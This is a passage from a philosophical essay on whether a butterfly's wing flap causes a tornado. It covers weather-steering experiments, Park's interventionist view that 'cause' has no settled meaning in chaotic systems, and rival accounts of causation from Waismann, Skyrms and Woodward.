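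Sawada and colleagues estimate that each intervention could cover less than 1,000 km², compared with about 100,000 km² in an earlier proposal to cool the ocean. Even so, taking half a gram of vapor from every kilogram of air in a layer 500 meters deep over 1,000 km² would remove almost 300,000 tonnes of water. The controller also had accurate hourly readings of wind, temperature and humidity from every second grid point in each direction, which no one has for a real cyclone. And since each forecast covered only an hour, chaos had little time to amplify an intervention. The experiment is therefore better evidence that carefully placed interventions might weaken a storm than that one as small as a flap could.

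A controller also needs a model that correctly predicts what a push would do. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* uses machine-learned forecasting models to look for ways to change rainfall. These models need much less computing power than physics-based ones, but relying on them could be risky when the push is small, because Selz and Craig found that some models of this kind fail to reproduce the fast growth of tiny differences. A controller who used such a model might overlook a push that would have worked.

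A flap a month before a tornado meets none of these requirements. Nobody knows the state of the air well enough to choose the right flap, no forecast reaches a month ahead, and a single flap allows no later corrections. If Lorenz was right that there is a fixed limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast, better measurements won't change this. But the air does respond to small pushes, so someone who knew everything about the atmosphere could use the flap. Even that person could not use John's sneeze, which came just before the tornado touched down.

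### Does "cause" have a settled meaning here?

Park uses interventionism to explain why theories of causation disagree about the butterfly, rather than to decide which of them is right. In daily life, we usually notice that two things go together, then test whether changing one changes the other. The dependences we find this way are nearly always predictable, so we have never had to decide whether "cause" means dependence or *predictable* dependence. In chaotic systems over long periods, one event can depend on another without depending on it predictably. Park concludes that there is no correct answer to whether the flap causes the tornado.

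This argument relies on an idea that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called *open texture* in 1945. A word has open texture if situations could arise in which its established use doesn't settle whether it applies. Park illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Villagers who live by a marsh use the word "glug" for the explosive gas they find there, which is methane. One of them travels abroad, finds acetylene, another explosive gas, and calls it glug. The villagers' past use of the word doesn't determine whether this is a mistake, because methane was the only explosive gas they had ever encountered.

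Brian Skyrms made a similar suggestion about causation in 1984. He described our everyday idea of it as an "amiably confused jumble" of ideas, including probability raising and the transfer of energy, which normally occur together. In certain experiments on entangled particles, some of these occur without the others, and we are then unsure whether to speak of causes. Park thinks we should keep the everyday idea as it is, and doubts that we could make it more precise anyway. Relativity did not change the ordinary idea of time, and physics may not change the ordinary idea of a cause either.

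Naftali Weinberger, Porter Williams and Woodward have described what the world must be like for causal reasoning to work, which they call its "worldly infrastructure". One requirement is that a system's large-scale behavior should not depend on its exact microscopic state. For example, a kettle boils when we switch it on, however its water molecules are moving. Where such conditions fail, they write, a system may be "unfriendly" to causal analysis. Weather a month ahead falls far short of this requirement, since a butterfly's wing movements can determine whether a tornado occurs.

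### The rival answers

Philosophers who think dependence is enough for causation can say that the flap is a cause, and that people are reluctant to call it one because we rarely mention causes we can't use. Those who think a cause must raise the probability of its effect can say that the flap is not a cause. Park objects that they then have to treat the flap just like John's sneeze, even though the sneeze is much more obviously not a cause.

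Woodward's 2021 definition also implies that the flap is not a cause. Park replies that if this definition captured what we mean by "cause", the flap would be as clear a non-cause as the rooster's crow. Yet physicists and philosophers who understand chaos often call the flap a cause, though not all of them do. According to *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026), "The point is not that a butterfly literally causes a storm", but that long-term prediction becomes impossible in practice.

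If Park's view is right, we would expect people to disagree about whether to call the flap a cause. They do, but this is weak evidence for the view. People also disagree about questions that have correct answers, and some people who call the flap a cause may not have considered that it leaves the probability of a tornado unchanged.

The comparison with "glug" has another weakness, because the villager had never met acetylene before, whereas people have thrown dice for thousands of years. Park acknowledges that dice and coins can produce a "butterfly effect" within seconds. Suppose you pick up a red die instead of a blue one and roll four sixes in a row. The chance was 1 in 1,296 with either die, so choosing the red one did not make the sixes more likely. But if you had chosen the blue one, you would very probably not have rolled four sixes.

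Long before chaos theory, then, people were familiar with outcomes that depended on a choice but couldn't be predicted from it. If people have no settled view on whether choosing the red die caused the sixes, Park's conclusion applies far beyond chaotic systems. If they do have one, the same view might apply to the butterfly. Researchers could find out by using Vasilyeva and colleagues' method and asking people to rate causal claims about dice.

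### What steering changes

The steering results count against part of Park's argument. Park thinks the flap lies outside the ordinary use of "cause" partly because nobody could use it to control anything. But what people can control depends on their instruments and computers. If an event had to be useful for control to count as a cause, an event that was not a cause last century could become one after forecasts improved, even though nothing about the event or its effects had changed.

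In one hypothetical case, a controller works out on Monday that a certain small push will prevent a tornado on Thursday, and delivers it with a mechanical wing. In another, a butterfly happens to give the air exactly the same push at the same place and time, and nobody notices. The weather is the same in both cases. It would be strange to say that the machine prevented the tornado and the butterfly did not, when the only difference is that somebody knew what the machine's push would do. This favors the view that dependence is enough for causation.

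Park could reply that three days is too short to test the claim that "cause" has no settled meaning, since Park limits that claim to long periods and accepts ordinary causal explanations of the weather over short ones. Park could also say that the machine differs from the butterfly in a way that matters, because a push chosen to suit the forecast makes the tornado less likely and a flap in general does not, even if one particular flap happens to match that push exactly.

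This reply preserves Park's claim about how people use the word "cause", which no weather simulation could refute. It does less to show that the flap itself lacks something a cause needs. The controller's forecast explains why someone chose that push, but it does not change how the push affects the air.
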